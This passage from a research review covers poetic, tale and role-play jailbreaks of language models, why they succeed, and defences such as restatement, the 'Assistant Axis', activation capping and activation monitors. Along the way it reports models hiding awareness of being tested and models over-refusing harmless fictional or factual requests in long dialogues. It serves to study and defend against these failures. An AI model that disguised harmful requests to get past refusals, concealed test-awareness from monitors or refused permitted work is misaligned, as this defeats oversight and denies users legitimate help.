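| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 10% | 33% | 25.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.8% | 8.9% | 50% | 57% | 55.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.9% | 23.3% | 65% | 77% | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 43.4% | 70% | 88% | 63.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5% | 49.6% | 70% | 94% | 61.5% |

All five models failed more often on the 2026 forms than on converted verse, and the Haiku model went from almost never failing to failing a quarter of the time. The judges and the rewriting model changed between the studies, which may explain some of the increase. But the 2026 forms also require the model to interpret the text, for example by translating or explaining it, whereas the converted poems mainly change the request's wording.

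All of these results come from one group at the company DEXAI and Sapienza University of Rome. The benchmark's code is public, and Inspect Evals lists it on its *AHB* page, so outside researchers can run it to check at least the latest results.

### Taking a poem apart

*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (Queiroz, 2025) is a literary scholar's early critique of the poetry study. The article tests no models, but argues that the study treats "poeticity" as one thing and never separates metre, rhyme, line breaks and figures of speech. It also objects that language models both wrote and judged the material, and that results in English and Italian may not carry over to other languages. Portuguese would need its own protocol with controlled metre, which takes care because a single line can have nine or ten syllables depending on how the reader merges vowels.

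Queiroz also suspected that experimental prose in the manner of *Finnegans Wake* would work better than verse, since it lacks the line breaks that make a poem easy to recognise. The closest later test, in the 2026 benchmark, gives this idea little support. Stream-of-consciousness memoir was the least successful of the benchmark's five forms, at 36.8%, though that is still almost ten times the rate for direct requests.

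Sorokoletova and colleagues ran an ablation study to find out which poetic features matter. They sorted poetic devices into sound (such as alliteration), vocabulary, syntax, structure (rhyme, metre and stanza) and meaning (imagery and metaphor). Using 30 pairs of poems and prose prompts, they removed one device at a time from poems that had succeeded as attacks, to test whether it was necessary, and added it to prose that had failed, to test whether it was sufficient. They then repeated this with combinations of devices.

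No device passed either test. On average, changing one device flipped the safety label in about 16% of cases in both directions. For example, removing the rhyme scheme turned 5 of 30 successful poems into refusals. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 7% to 34%, and rewording alone may flip some borderline answers, regardless of which device is changed.

Adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but rhyme was not the cause. To make the lines rhyme, the researchers had replaced explicit harmful words with synonyms. They then moved the explicit words from the prose into the poems, which changed the labels consistently. Swapping in moderately neutral words did not change them consistently. Vocabulary is therefore closer to being a cause than the paper suggests in its main conclusion, that irregularities of style accumulate. A model that refuses requests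 because they contain familiar dangerous words will fail when those words are missing, as they tend to be in poems.

The group also examined Qwen3-14B's attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. They summarised the weights over the first 50 tokens of each reply as 72 numbers. Each number is the average attention to one of six kinds of prompt token (such as figurative language, harmful content or punctuation) in one of three stages of the reply and one of four groups of layers. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on these numbers. A probe could tell poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Probes were much less accurate at predicting whether an answer would be unsafe, at 65.8% for poems and 67.3% for prose prompts.

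The model therefore processes poems differently from prose, but this difference is little help in predicting which poems will succeed. The 98.5% is less impressive than it looks, because the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose and attention to punctuation was the strongest clue to the format. The model may still have detected the harm even though the safety signal in attention was weak. Sorokoletova and colleagues suspect that much of the relevant computation happens elsewhere in the network.

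### Three explanations

Three explanations could account for the effect of literary form. The coverage explanation is that safety training uses mostly plain prose, so a model can understand poems from pre-training but hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests written as poems. The recognition explanation is that metaphor hides the harmful purpose from the model. The task explanation is that a poem or story makes the model treat the request as literary work, and the aim of doing that work well competes with refusal. Bisconti and colleagues favour the coverage explanation for poems and add the task explanation for tales, but say that both probably play a part in each.

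The recognition explanation does not easily explain detailed unsafe answers, because a model cannot describe how to do something unless it has worked out, at some level, what the poem asks for. It might still miss that the thing is harmful. Failure to understand could instead explain some of the safe answers. Within the GPT-5 family, the smallest model gave the fewest unsafe answers to converted verse (1.5%, against 6.1% for the largest), and Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may be unable to decode the metaphors. Labelling answers only as "safe" or "unsafe" cannot test this, because confused replies and refusals both count as safe.

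Researchers can test whether a model understands a disguised request without letting it answer. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) did this for changes of script, such as Arabic written in Latin letters. The test gave the model a rewritten harmful request and four similar candidate meanings, then recorded which meaning it rated most likely. Qwen3-4B picked the right meaning 78.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it did not use that meaning when asked to respond, refusing only 5% of these requests, compared with 94% in Arabic script.

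The same study shows that a falling refusal rate can be misleading. Across ten models, refusals dropped from 93.2% in Arabic script to 25.4% in Latin letters, but 64.2% of the replies to the Latin-letter version were off topic. Specific harmful content appeared in at most 4.5% of replies for any model and script change. The poetry studies graded harm directly, so they don't count every non-refusal as a successful attack. Bin Safi's multiple-choice test would still be useful for poems, since it could show whether a small model refuses the request or doesn't understand it.

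Evidence from role-play suggests that a model can detect a harmful request and still answer it. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, put harmful requests inside role-play prompts for four open models. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured how the model's activations differed between the two, both at the request and at the start of the answer. A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as it is without role-play.

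When role-play overturned a refusal, the difference stayed at 0.75–0.80 at the request but fell to 0.09–0.14 at the start of the answer. When the model still refused, the difference at the start of the answer was 0.26–0.30. Editing the activations at that point to restore the lost difference brought refusals back, which is evidence that these activations influence whether the model refuses. *HARC* (2026) likewise finds that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B represent harmfulness and refusal separately in some layers.

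This counts against the recognition explanation for role-play, where the harmful request is still stated openly. A poem may weaken the signal earlier, because it rewrites the request itself. Applying the same measurement to poems would help decide between the explanations. A weak signal at the request would suggest that the model failed to recognise the harm. If the signal were strong there but faded before the answer, the model would have recognised the harm without acting on it, which fits either of the other two explanations.

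Separating the coverage explanation from the task explanation requires a different experiment, one that presents both plain and poetic requests with and without an interpretive task. If verse raised the success rate without the task, that would support the coverage explanation. If the task raised it in plain prose, that would support the task explanation. Chowdhury and colleagues tried something similar in Llama 3.1 8B by moving internal signals between prompts that asked the model to act out a scenario and prompts that asked it to analyse one. This changed how often the model complied, but so did moving signals between two wordings of the analysis instruction, so the result was inconclusive.

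Their tests of the role-play prompts also suggest that there may be no single cause. They divided each prompt into a persona, a scenario and a set of task instructions, and tried every combination. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. The scenario and the instructions each had a larger effect when combined than alone. The evidence so far on literary forms also fits a mixture of causes. The vocabulary result supports the coverage explanation, while the higher rates for forms with an interpretive task suggest that the task has a separate effect.

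### Restating the request before judging it

If unfamiliar style is the problem, one defence is to restate each request in plain language before the model responds. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, tested this on emotional tone. They rewrote 512 harmful requests in eleven tones, such as fearful, curious and polite, and sent them to 16 models. They then had a second model, GPT-4.1, restate each request neutrally. For Llama 3.3 70B on one of the three sets of requests, the attack success rate was 10.5% with the original wording, 63.0% with the added tone and 14.0% after restatement.

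The increase from tone looks inflated. On that set, no single tone succeeded more than 13.8% of the time on average, but the results by model average 36% across the 16 models. The higher figure seems to count a request as successful if any of the eleven tones worked, which gives the attacker eleven tries instead of the one allowed for the original wording. The experiment also used GPT-4.1 to write the more natural of the toned versions, to rewrite them in a neutral tone and to judge the replies.

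Restatement also seems to remove more than tone. On a set of known jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 60.9% with added tone to 7.0% after restatement, compared with 49.4% for the original wording. The rewriting model may have removed the original jailbreak or softened the harmful request itself. Softening a harmful request is fine, but a novelist or chemistry student with a legitimate request could get an answer to a blander question than the one they asked.

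A model can also do the restating itself. Bin Safi asked models to convert a rewritten request back to ordinary script and then respond to that version. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script change, and the increase depended on how accurately the model had decoded the text. Metaphors are harder to decode than spellings because a metaphor has no single correct reading. *DoubtProbe* (2026) identifies the same dependence in defences that look for hidden malicious intent, which work only if they recover that intent correctly.

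Restating requests in plain language may work worse on tales than on poems. A faithful restatement of a harmful poem is a harmful request, which the model has been trained to refuse, but a tale with an analysis task remains a request to analyse a story even when restated faithfully. To expose the harm, the rewriting model would have to predict what the analysis will reveal, which means assessing the request as well as rewording it. Similarly, filters that check only a model's output can miss harmful content when the reply is metaphorical.

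Other proposals change the model instead of the prompt. *HARC* proposes training that ties a model's recognition of harm more closely to its refusals. This should help most if the model detects the harm in a poem but doesn't refuse. In a cruder version of this idea, Chowdhury and colleagues shifted activations to cancel the average effect of the role-play scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 13 to 72 points, depending on the model, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 87.4 points in Gemma 2 9B.

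## How a model leaves its assistant character, and a method that holds it there

A more selective method than the one Chowdhury and colleagues tried would act only once a model has moved away from its usual character, so it would need to measure how far the model has moved. Researchers from two AI safety training programmes, MATS and Anthropic Fellows, developed such a measure and method in *The Assistant Axis*, a January 2026 study later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They worked with three open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

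### A map of 275 characters

A model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers called activations. Each list gives a point in a space, just as two numbers give a point on a map. If a model playing a pirate computes similar activations whatever the topic, averaging them over many replies should show where the pirate persona is in that space.

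The researchers drew up 275 roles, from editor and debugger to jester, ghost and hive. For each role, they wrote five system prompts and asked the model the same 240 questions under each one, such as what it thinks of people who take credit for others' work. This produced 1,200 replies per role. A model judge sorted the replies into full role-play (the model never mentions being an AI), partial role-play and none. The researchers then averaged the middle layer's activations over all the tokens in a role's replies, keeping full and partial role-play separate. For the default assistant, they asked the same questions with no system prompt, or with one that told the model to answer as itself. The questions were the same for every role, so the differences between the averages come mainly from the roles rather than the topics.

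*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the result as a cloud of points in activation space. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, then the longest direction at right angles to the first, and so on, until a few directions describe most of the cloud's shape. Accounting for 70% of the spread between roles took 4 directions in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

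The first direction had nearly the same meaning in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lay toward one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants toward the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the default assistant was 0.03 from the consultants' end. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 0.27 from the nearer end. So the main difference between characters inside these models seems to be how much they resemble the assistant.

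But the cloud's longest direction depends on which characters are included. The researchers compiled the list with help from Claude Sonnet 4, and a list with fewer characters such as ghosts and leviathans might have produced a different longest direction. The map's directions also accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat replies. The rest probably concerns content and grammar.

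The researchers defined the Assistant Axis more directly, by subtraction:

v = mean activation of the default assistant − mean activation of the fully played roles

The axis, v, is the assistant's average activations minus those of the average role-playing character. Its cosine similarity with the first principal component is above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Subtraction is the safer way to find the axis, because in another model, Llama 3.1 70B, the first component did not clearly separate the assistant from other roles. A reply's position on the axis, written ⟨h,v⟩, is the sum of its activations, h, each multiplied by the matching number in v after v is scaled to length 1. More assistant-like replies score higher.

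Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply a similar subtraction to single traits such as sycophancy. Researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first. They can use the resulting direction to detect when further training is making a model more sycophantic, and *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) also lists monitoring during deployment as a use. *The Assistant Axis* repeated its whole analysis with 240 traits in place of roles. The main direction again had assistant-like traits (conscientious, methodical, calm) at one end and traits such as flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other.

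Part of this structure seems to come from pre-training. Gemma's base model produced nearly the same map, but the researchers had given it the finished model's replies, so the match may mostly reflect two closely related models processing the same text. The researchers got better evidence by pushing two base models toward the assistant end and having them complete openings such as "My job is to". The push made the completions describe therapists and consultants more often, and people with a religious calling less often. This fits Marks and colleagues' account that post-training selects the Assistant from characters the model has already learned.

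### Pushing a model along the axis

A direction can correlate with a behaviour without influencing it. Researchers test for influence by steering, which means adding a fixed multiple of the direction to a model's activations while it runs.

The first steering test used 50 roles close to the assistant, such as economist and debugger. Without steering, the models took on these roles while still describing themselves as AI. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the assistant end, it described itself in the economist role as born in São Paulo, and in the debugger role as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience. Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters, and Llama split evenly between human and nonhuman ones. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role.

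The second test used persona-based jailbreaks that Shah and colleagues published in 2023. Each one tells the model to play a character likely to go along with a harmful request, then asks a harmful question. The researchers sampled 1,100 pairs of persona and question, covering 44 kinds of harm. They used a model to judge the replies, and it agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 replies. The attacks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the persona.

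Steering toward the assistant end sharply reduced harmful answers. The models mostly still engaged with the question but gave harmless answers. For example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, suggested a boycott instead of sabotage.

An outside group has since reproduced this effect. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) combined a different persona jailbreak with harmful requests in nine languages. Steering Qwen 3 32B toward the assistant lowered the rate of clearly harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%, and steering it away raised the rate to 57.7%.

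### Four kinds of conversation

To see whether models leave the assistant's region without a jailbreak, the researchers simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. For each domain, they invented five users with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. One user seeking emotional support was a graduate student who froze whenever an adviser gave minor feedback. The researchers ran the whole experiment three times, once each with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 playing the users. The tested model had no system prompt.

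The models mostly stayed near the assistant end in coding and writing conversations, but ended up much further away in therapy-like and philosophical ones. This pattern appeared, with some variation, in all three models with all three simulated users. Llama moved most in philosophical conversations, and Gemma also moved in some of the writing ones, probably because users asked for particular creative voices.

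The simulated users may have exaggerated how far the model moved from its assistant character. The researchers told them to behave naturally, but also said their purpose was "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model. A user with that goal probably presses a chatbot about its inner life harder than most people do. But users in all four domains had the same goal, so it cannot by itself explain why the model was more stable in coding conversations than in therapy ones. The researchers checked whether the transcripts seemed natural, and they recommend a study with human users.

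Fifteen turns of coding help are also short by current standards. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations on transcripts of long sessions in which an AI agent writes software. It found substantial drift in some models, mainly in how they described themselves and in their tone. Condensing the earlier conversation did not reliably reverse the drift. The benchmark measured behaviour rather than position on the axis. The models also continued transcripts that other models had produced, so the results do not show how far a model would drift in a session of its own.

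### How much the latest message explains

"Drift" suggests that a model slides away gradually, with each reply starting from where the last one ended. The researchers tested this by converting about 15,000 user messages per model into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They used each message to predict the next reply's position on the axis and how much that position had changed since the model's previous reply. They scored the predictions with R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for.

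The latest message predicted the reply's position well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but predicted the change in position poorly (R² of 0.10). The researchers conclude that a reply's position depends mostly on the message it answers and less on the model's earlier position.

The second figure doesn't establish hidden momentum, because a model without any would give a similar result. Suppose a message's emotional intensity, from 0 to 10, completely determined the position of the reply. A message of intensity 8 would then always put the reply in the same place, but the change from the previous reply would be large if the previous message had an intensity of 2 and small if it had been 7. The latest message alone would not be enough to predict that change.

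On this reading, much of the drift comes from the user's messages. If a user starts by talking about a pottery class and moves on to shaking hands and despair, the model replies differently at each step because the messages are different. Four kinds of message were associated with positions far from the assistant: pressing the model to reflect on itself, demanding descriptions of its experience, asking for a specific authorial voice and disclosing emotional distress. Bounded tasks, technical questions, requests for edits and how-to questions kept the model close to the assistant.

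The conversation history may still matter, for two reasons. The messages came from all four domains, so some of the high R² must reflect differences between domains, such as between a question about Python and a confession. And a user's tenth message depends on the nine replies before it, so the model's earlier behaviour may affect its later replies by changing what the user writes. A cleaner test would be to send the tenth message to the same model in a fresh chat and compare the position of its reply with that of the original.

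One of the study's example conversations suggests that both the kind of message and the number of turns matter. The first message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its position dropped at once. Questions about the broker's background lowered it further, while requests for practical explanations raised it. After several of these requests, Qwen was back in its normal range. It then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

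Characters assigned by a prompt also fade over long conversations, and the model often drifts back toward its default character. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found this with sarcastic and cold personas.

### Position and harmful answers

A model can move away from its assistant character without becoming harmful. To measure the risk, the researchers created 2,750 opening turns by combining each of the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions, and recorded the position of each reply. They then paired each opening with each of 440 harmful questions as the second turn, which gave about 1.2 million two-turn conversations.

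Openings further from the assistant led to more harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model, and replies at the assistant end were rarely harmful. Position accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation between openings (the correlation squared). Much of the rest depended on which character the model was playing. An angel and a demon lie at similar distances from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

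Distance alone is therefore a poor alarm, because it would also flag the angel. It works better as a sign that the model has left the region where its safety training is most dependable. The experiment placed models at different positions by assigning them roles, so it is only indirect evidence about models that reach those positions through an emotional conversation.

### A floor under the assistant's position

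Steering a model toward the assistant character changes every reply, including those that need no correction. Anthropic says this could harm the model's abilities, and that it developed activation capping for this reason. Activation capping changes the activations only when their position falls below a set value τ.

The formula follows from that aim. Let h be the activations at one layer and v the axis, scaled to length 1. Adding a·v to h raises the position ⟨h,v⟩ by exactly a and changes nothing at right angles to the axis. If the position is below τ, the amount needed is τ − ⟨h,v⟩. If it is at or above τ, the amount is zero. Both cases fit into one expression, a = −min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0), which gives the update rule:

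h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here is an example with two activations instead of several thousand. Let v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 2.

| | h before | Position before | min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0) | h after | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | (3, −1) | 0.6×3 + 0.8×(−1) = 1.0 | −1.0 | (3.6, −0.2) | 2.0 |
| Token B | (3, 2) | 0.6×3 + 0.8×2 = 3.4 | 0 | (3, 2) | 3.4 |

Token A is below the threshold, so the rule adds one v and brings it up to 2. Token B is above the threshold, so the rule leaves it unchanged. Constant steering at the same strength would also have moved B, to 4.4.

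Despite its name, this kind of cap sets a lower limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which reuses the method against models that game the scoring of a task, calls an upper limit a "cap" and a lower limit a "floor". The two are the same operation, because a lower limit along v is an upper limit along the opposite direction.

The researchers chose τ from the positions of 912,000 replies, given by the default assistant and by the assigned roles and traits. They tried four percentiles of these positions, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. The default assistant's average reply also lies roughly there. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the later half of each network. They did not test capping on Gemma.

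With the best settings, harmful answers to the persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, though Anthropic gives the reduction as "roughly 50%". Performance did not fall overall on four tests covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly raised a few scores.

This is a large effect for such a simple change, but many attacks still work. A jailbreak that succeeds at least 65% of the time would still succeed on more than a quarter of attempts after a 60% cut. The jailbreaks also dated from 2023, so the result doesn't cover adaptive attacks, which attackers design with the defence in mind. The study didn't include poems or tales either, and these may disguise a harmful request without moving the model out of character.

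The figures may also make the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and reported the best one on the same kinds of tests they had used to choose it. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) recommends fixing the setting first and then measuring both behaviour and ability on separate tests. The four ability tests also don't measure over-refusal, the problem that made Chowdhury and colleagues' intervention impractical.

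### Replaying conversations with the cap

The researchers also sent the capped model the user messages from several conversations that had gone wrong. In the broker conversation, Qwen still accepted the role but steered the user toward legal alternatives or refused.

In another conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was waking up, a belief some real users have formed. Qwen hedged at first, but when the user mentioned that their family was worried, it assured the user that they were "touching the edges of something real". The capped model discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and did not encourage the belief.

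The remaining two conversations involved users in emotional distress. Qwen offered itself as a permanent companion to a user who was cutting off contact with other people, and it missed a possible reference to suicide. Llama claimed a special bond with a user, then endorsed that user's wish to leave the world behind. With the cap, both models still offered support but suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognised the messages as signs of serious distress.

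The replays show that the cap can change a reply at the point where it matters most, but not how often it would, because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly. Keeping the user's messages fixed makes the replies easier to compare, but a real user would have reacted to the different replies. Someone who wants a devoted companion might push harder against a more reserved chatbot, or leave it for another one. The researchers don't claim that the capped replies were the best way to respond to a person at risk.

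### Other languages and other changes

The published axis and threshold come from English text. Yoo and colleagues repeated the procedure in 31 languages on Qwen 3 32B, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, so the basic result replicates with a much smaller sample.

The other languages gave different axes. Their similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, with an average of 0.743. Noise explains only part of the difference, because two separate runs in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886. Similarity to English rose with a language's share of the web pages in a large public crawl (rank correlation 0.774). Chinese was the main exception, with a similarity of only 0.621 despite having plenty of text online. Yoo and colleagues suggest that training on politically sensitive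 topics may have added an element of rule-following to Qwen's Chinese assistant.

English was the only language in which the default assistant's average position lay above the English threshold for capping. In the other 30, the cap would alter the model's activations in ordinary conversations, most of all in the languages with the least text. Yoo and colleagues did not run the capped model in those languages, so the effect on its replies is unknown. They did test steering, and steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than steering along the English one. This small difference suggests that the English axis works tolerably well in other languages, even where the English threshold does not. GPT-5.6 Sol produced all the translations, and no human checked them.

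A second weakness is that the method assumes one straight line represents the assistant. The original researchers call this assumption "likely flawed", and later work supports their doubt. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examined models trained on insecure code, which makes some models express a wish to harm people. The training shifted the personas along a line and also reduced the number of directions in which they differed from one another. A floor along a single axis would not restore those differences.

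In one study, models moved along the axis but holding them in place made no difference. *Social Priors* (2026) studied models after further training on different descriptions of AI users, and all four trained versions had moved away from the assistant end. The researchers applied the released cap for Qwen 3 32B, but it did not affect the behaviour they were studying, which they measured as "own-world endorsement". Movement along the axis can therefore accompany a change in behaviour without causing it, so anyone using the cap on a new problem has to test it there.

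### The cost to wanted role-play

Because the threshold is near the assistant's average, a cap pulls back nearly any reply that is less assistant-like than usual, including a villain's dialogue, whether a novelist or a jailbreaker asked for it. The study found that asking for a particular authorial voice moves models away from the assistant, so an editor who asks a capped model for a rougher, more ironic paragraph may get a blander one. The broker conversation shows that a capped model can still take on a role, but none of the four ability tests measured how well it plays a role.

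The cap may also change ordinary replies a little. If the threshold is close to the average, many normal replies must fall slightly below it, and the cap will nudge them upward. Anthropic says the method leaves most behaviour untouched. Given the test scores, that may be true of what the model writes, but it is less likely to be true of the activations.

A narrower approach removes one unwanted character and leaves the others alone. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) do this by changing the model's weights, the permanent numbers that training sets. They chose this approach mainly because anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off a cap. They targeted five personas (sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil) in six models and paired each persona with a desirable counterpart that answered the same questions.

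The PACE method subtracts the counterpart's activations from the unwanted persona's to find a direction. It then trains the model so that prompts for the unwanted persona no longer push it far in that direction, while the rest of its activations stay close to the counterpart's so that it can still answer sensibly. Two older methods scored 73.7 and 75.0 out of 100 on forgetting an impolite persona, but only about 1 out of 100 on the quality of their replies, which were no longer rude because they no longer made sense. PACE suppressed the personas and kept the replies coherent, though it moderately reduced the model's general ability. The developer must also name the unwanted character in advance, whereas a cap works against characters nobody has thought of.

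### Monitoring activations in deployed products

Measuring a model's position on the axis is simpler than changing it. The original researchers suggest monitoring this position in real time to detect when a model is losing its intended character. Anthropic and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia offer a public demonstration that shows the position during a chat, with and without the cap.

The monitors closest to everyday use detect something other than persona drift. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's activations to detect requests for help with hacking. They need little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations, but those trained on short inputs did not work reliably on long ones. The same weakness would be serious in a monitor for persona drift, which has to work late in long conversations.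 In November 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* reported that such classifiers were still not widely adopted, partly because checking every token requires building them into the software that runs the model.

Anthropic has also developed a method that turns activations into readable text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which one model writes a description of a set of activations and a second model tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which encourages more informative descriptions. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its replies never mentioned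 this.

Lindsey argued in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that improving and deploying monitors that read activations had become more urgent. More capable models may do more of their thinking without writing it down, so checking their replies and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey, who also worked on the Assistant Axis, wants these monitors to catch misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down, a broader task than tracking its persona.

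Capping is further from everyday use. The original study listed running it in a product as an open problem, and the follow-up tests by Yoo and colleagues and in *Social Priors* both used Qwen 3 32B, a model from 2025. A company would also have to decide which products to use it in. A homework helper could probably run with the cap all the time, but a storytelling app needs the model to move away from its assistant character, which the cap prevents.

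## Role-play over a hundred rounds

A character assigned in the system prompt tends to fade as a conversation goes on, which is a problem for a storytelling app. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Persistent Personas?* over dialogues of 102 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs.

### One test question, ten lengths of history

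The researchers had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, an office manager from a television comedy. They used two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also ran each model through the same dialogues with no assigned character to see its default behaviour.

There were two kinds of dialogue. In the persona-directed ones, the user interviewed the character, asking where it grew up or what it feared. In the goal-oriented ones, the user made unrelated requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers fixed the user's messages in advance, so the user never reacted to what the model wrote.

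They then cut each dialogue at ten points, from beginning to end, and asked the same test questions after each cut. For example, a model playing Lestat is asked how to kill a neighbour before the interview starts, then in separate runs after 11 rounds, after 22, and so on up to 102. No test question is included in the history for another, so a change in the answers comes from the dialogue.

A model judge graded most of the answers, and one of the researchers checked 50 for each type of test. The two agreed on 98% of refusals. On general instructions, where the judge picked the better of two answers, they agreed only 58% of the time, not much better than chance. The results on general instructions are therefore much less certain than those on refusals.

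### Back to the default

The table shows how the models' behaviour changed as the dialogues grew, averaged over models and characters.

| Measure | Interviews | Unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, style and staying in character | Fell | Fell further |
| Answers to questions about the character | Got worse | Got worse to a similar degree |
| Answers to general instructions | Improved toward the default | Improved, then got worse |
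| Refusals of unsafe requests | Rose toward the default | Rose toward the default |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Rose | Did not rise |

The models always had room for the character's description. Their longest dialogues were between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens long, and every model could take in at least 131,000.

As the characters faded, the models moved back toward their default behaviour. On a personality questionnaire, their answers moved away from the character's known traits and toward the answers the same model gave with no character. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also searched for sets of words that distinguished in-character replies from default ones. For example, "Gaston" together with "fights" marked replies by Gaston, the boastful hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, while "As an AI" marked default replies. The researchers found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns at the end of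 the dialogues than at the start (95% confidence interval 36.5% to 45.7%).

Models lost their characters faster when given unrelated requests than when interviewed, even in dialogues with the same number of tokens, so length was not the only cause. This agrees with the finding in *The Assistant Axis* that practical tasks keep a model close to its assistant character. Models also lost their characters in the interviews, which come closest to showing the effect of length alone because nearly every message invites the model to speak in character. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost some.

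Playing a character also made the models less accurate on IFBench for most of the dialogue. IFBench tests precise instructions, such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions. On general instructions, the gap between models with and without a character narrowed as the character faded, but that doesn't help someone who needs the model to stay in character. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a tutor that is supposed to ask questions instead of giving answers. If it goes back to explaining, what it says may be correct, but the student no longer gets the intended lesson.

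### More refusals of both kinds

The models refused unsafe requests more often as the conversations grew longer, whereas simply wearing down everything they had learned or been told would have made refusals rarer. With no conversation history, the models answered more unsafe requests in character than they did by default, and this difference shrank as the characters faded. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, began to answer a question about killing someone painfully when the question opened the conversation, but refused outright when it came after 102 rounds of interview.

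The change improved safety because the default was more cautious than the characters. If an operator used the system prompt to make a model more cautious than its default, for example by telling it not to discuss drug doses, fading could reduce safety.

The early difference may also look larger than it was, because the judge counted only explicit refusals and did not measure how much dangerous help the models gave. When someone asked Gemma 3 4B how to "snipe" a local politician, it replied as Michael Scott with advice on exposing the politician's lack of connection with the people. That reply is harmless, but it counts as answering an unsafe request.

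Over-refusal also rose, but only in the interviews. Gemma 3 27B, playing a witch called Mary Sibley, at first gave advice on staging a massacre for a television show. After 102 rounds it refused to help, "even for a fictional TV show". The persona fading towards the model's default behaviour does not explain this rise well. At the start, the models refused more harmless requests in character than by default, so fading should have lowered the rate.

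Some of these refusals were part of playing the character. When asked for Minnie Mouse's home address, Gemini 2.5 Flash replied as the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff that she was not "some Disney character's personal assistant". When it wasn't playing a character, the model gave the address as Mickey's Toontown. But in the Mary Sibley refusal, the model dropped the character.

The dialogue may explain why over-refusal rose only in interviews. A question about a massacre stands out after a hundred personal questions, but not after a hundred varied requests. The study did not test this, but one example fits. After the interview, Gemma 3 27B as Lestat refused to say what kind of drug crack is, but after the unrelated requests it explained the drug and its dangers. The benchmark classes that question as unsafe, so the refusal counts as a success, although the answer would be in an encyclopaedia.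 Some of the rise in "safe" refusals may therefore be over-refusal too.

### Fading attention

An older explanation for fading personas is that the system prompt gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. A model's attention weights over the earlier tokens add up to 1, so if it spread its attention evenly, a 200-token system prompt would get 20% of it in an input of 1,000 tokens and 0.2% in an input of 100,000. Real attention is uneven, so researchers have to measure the decline.

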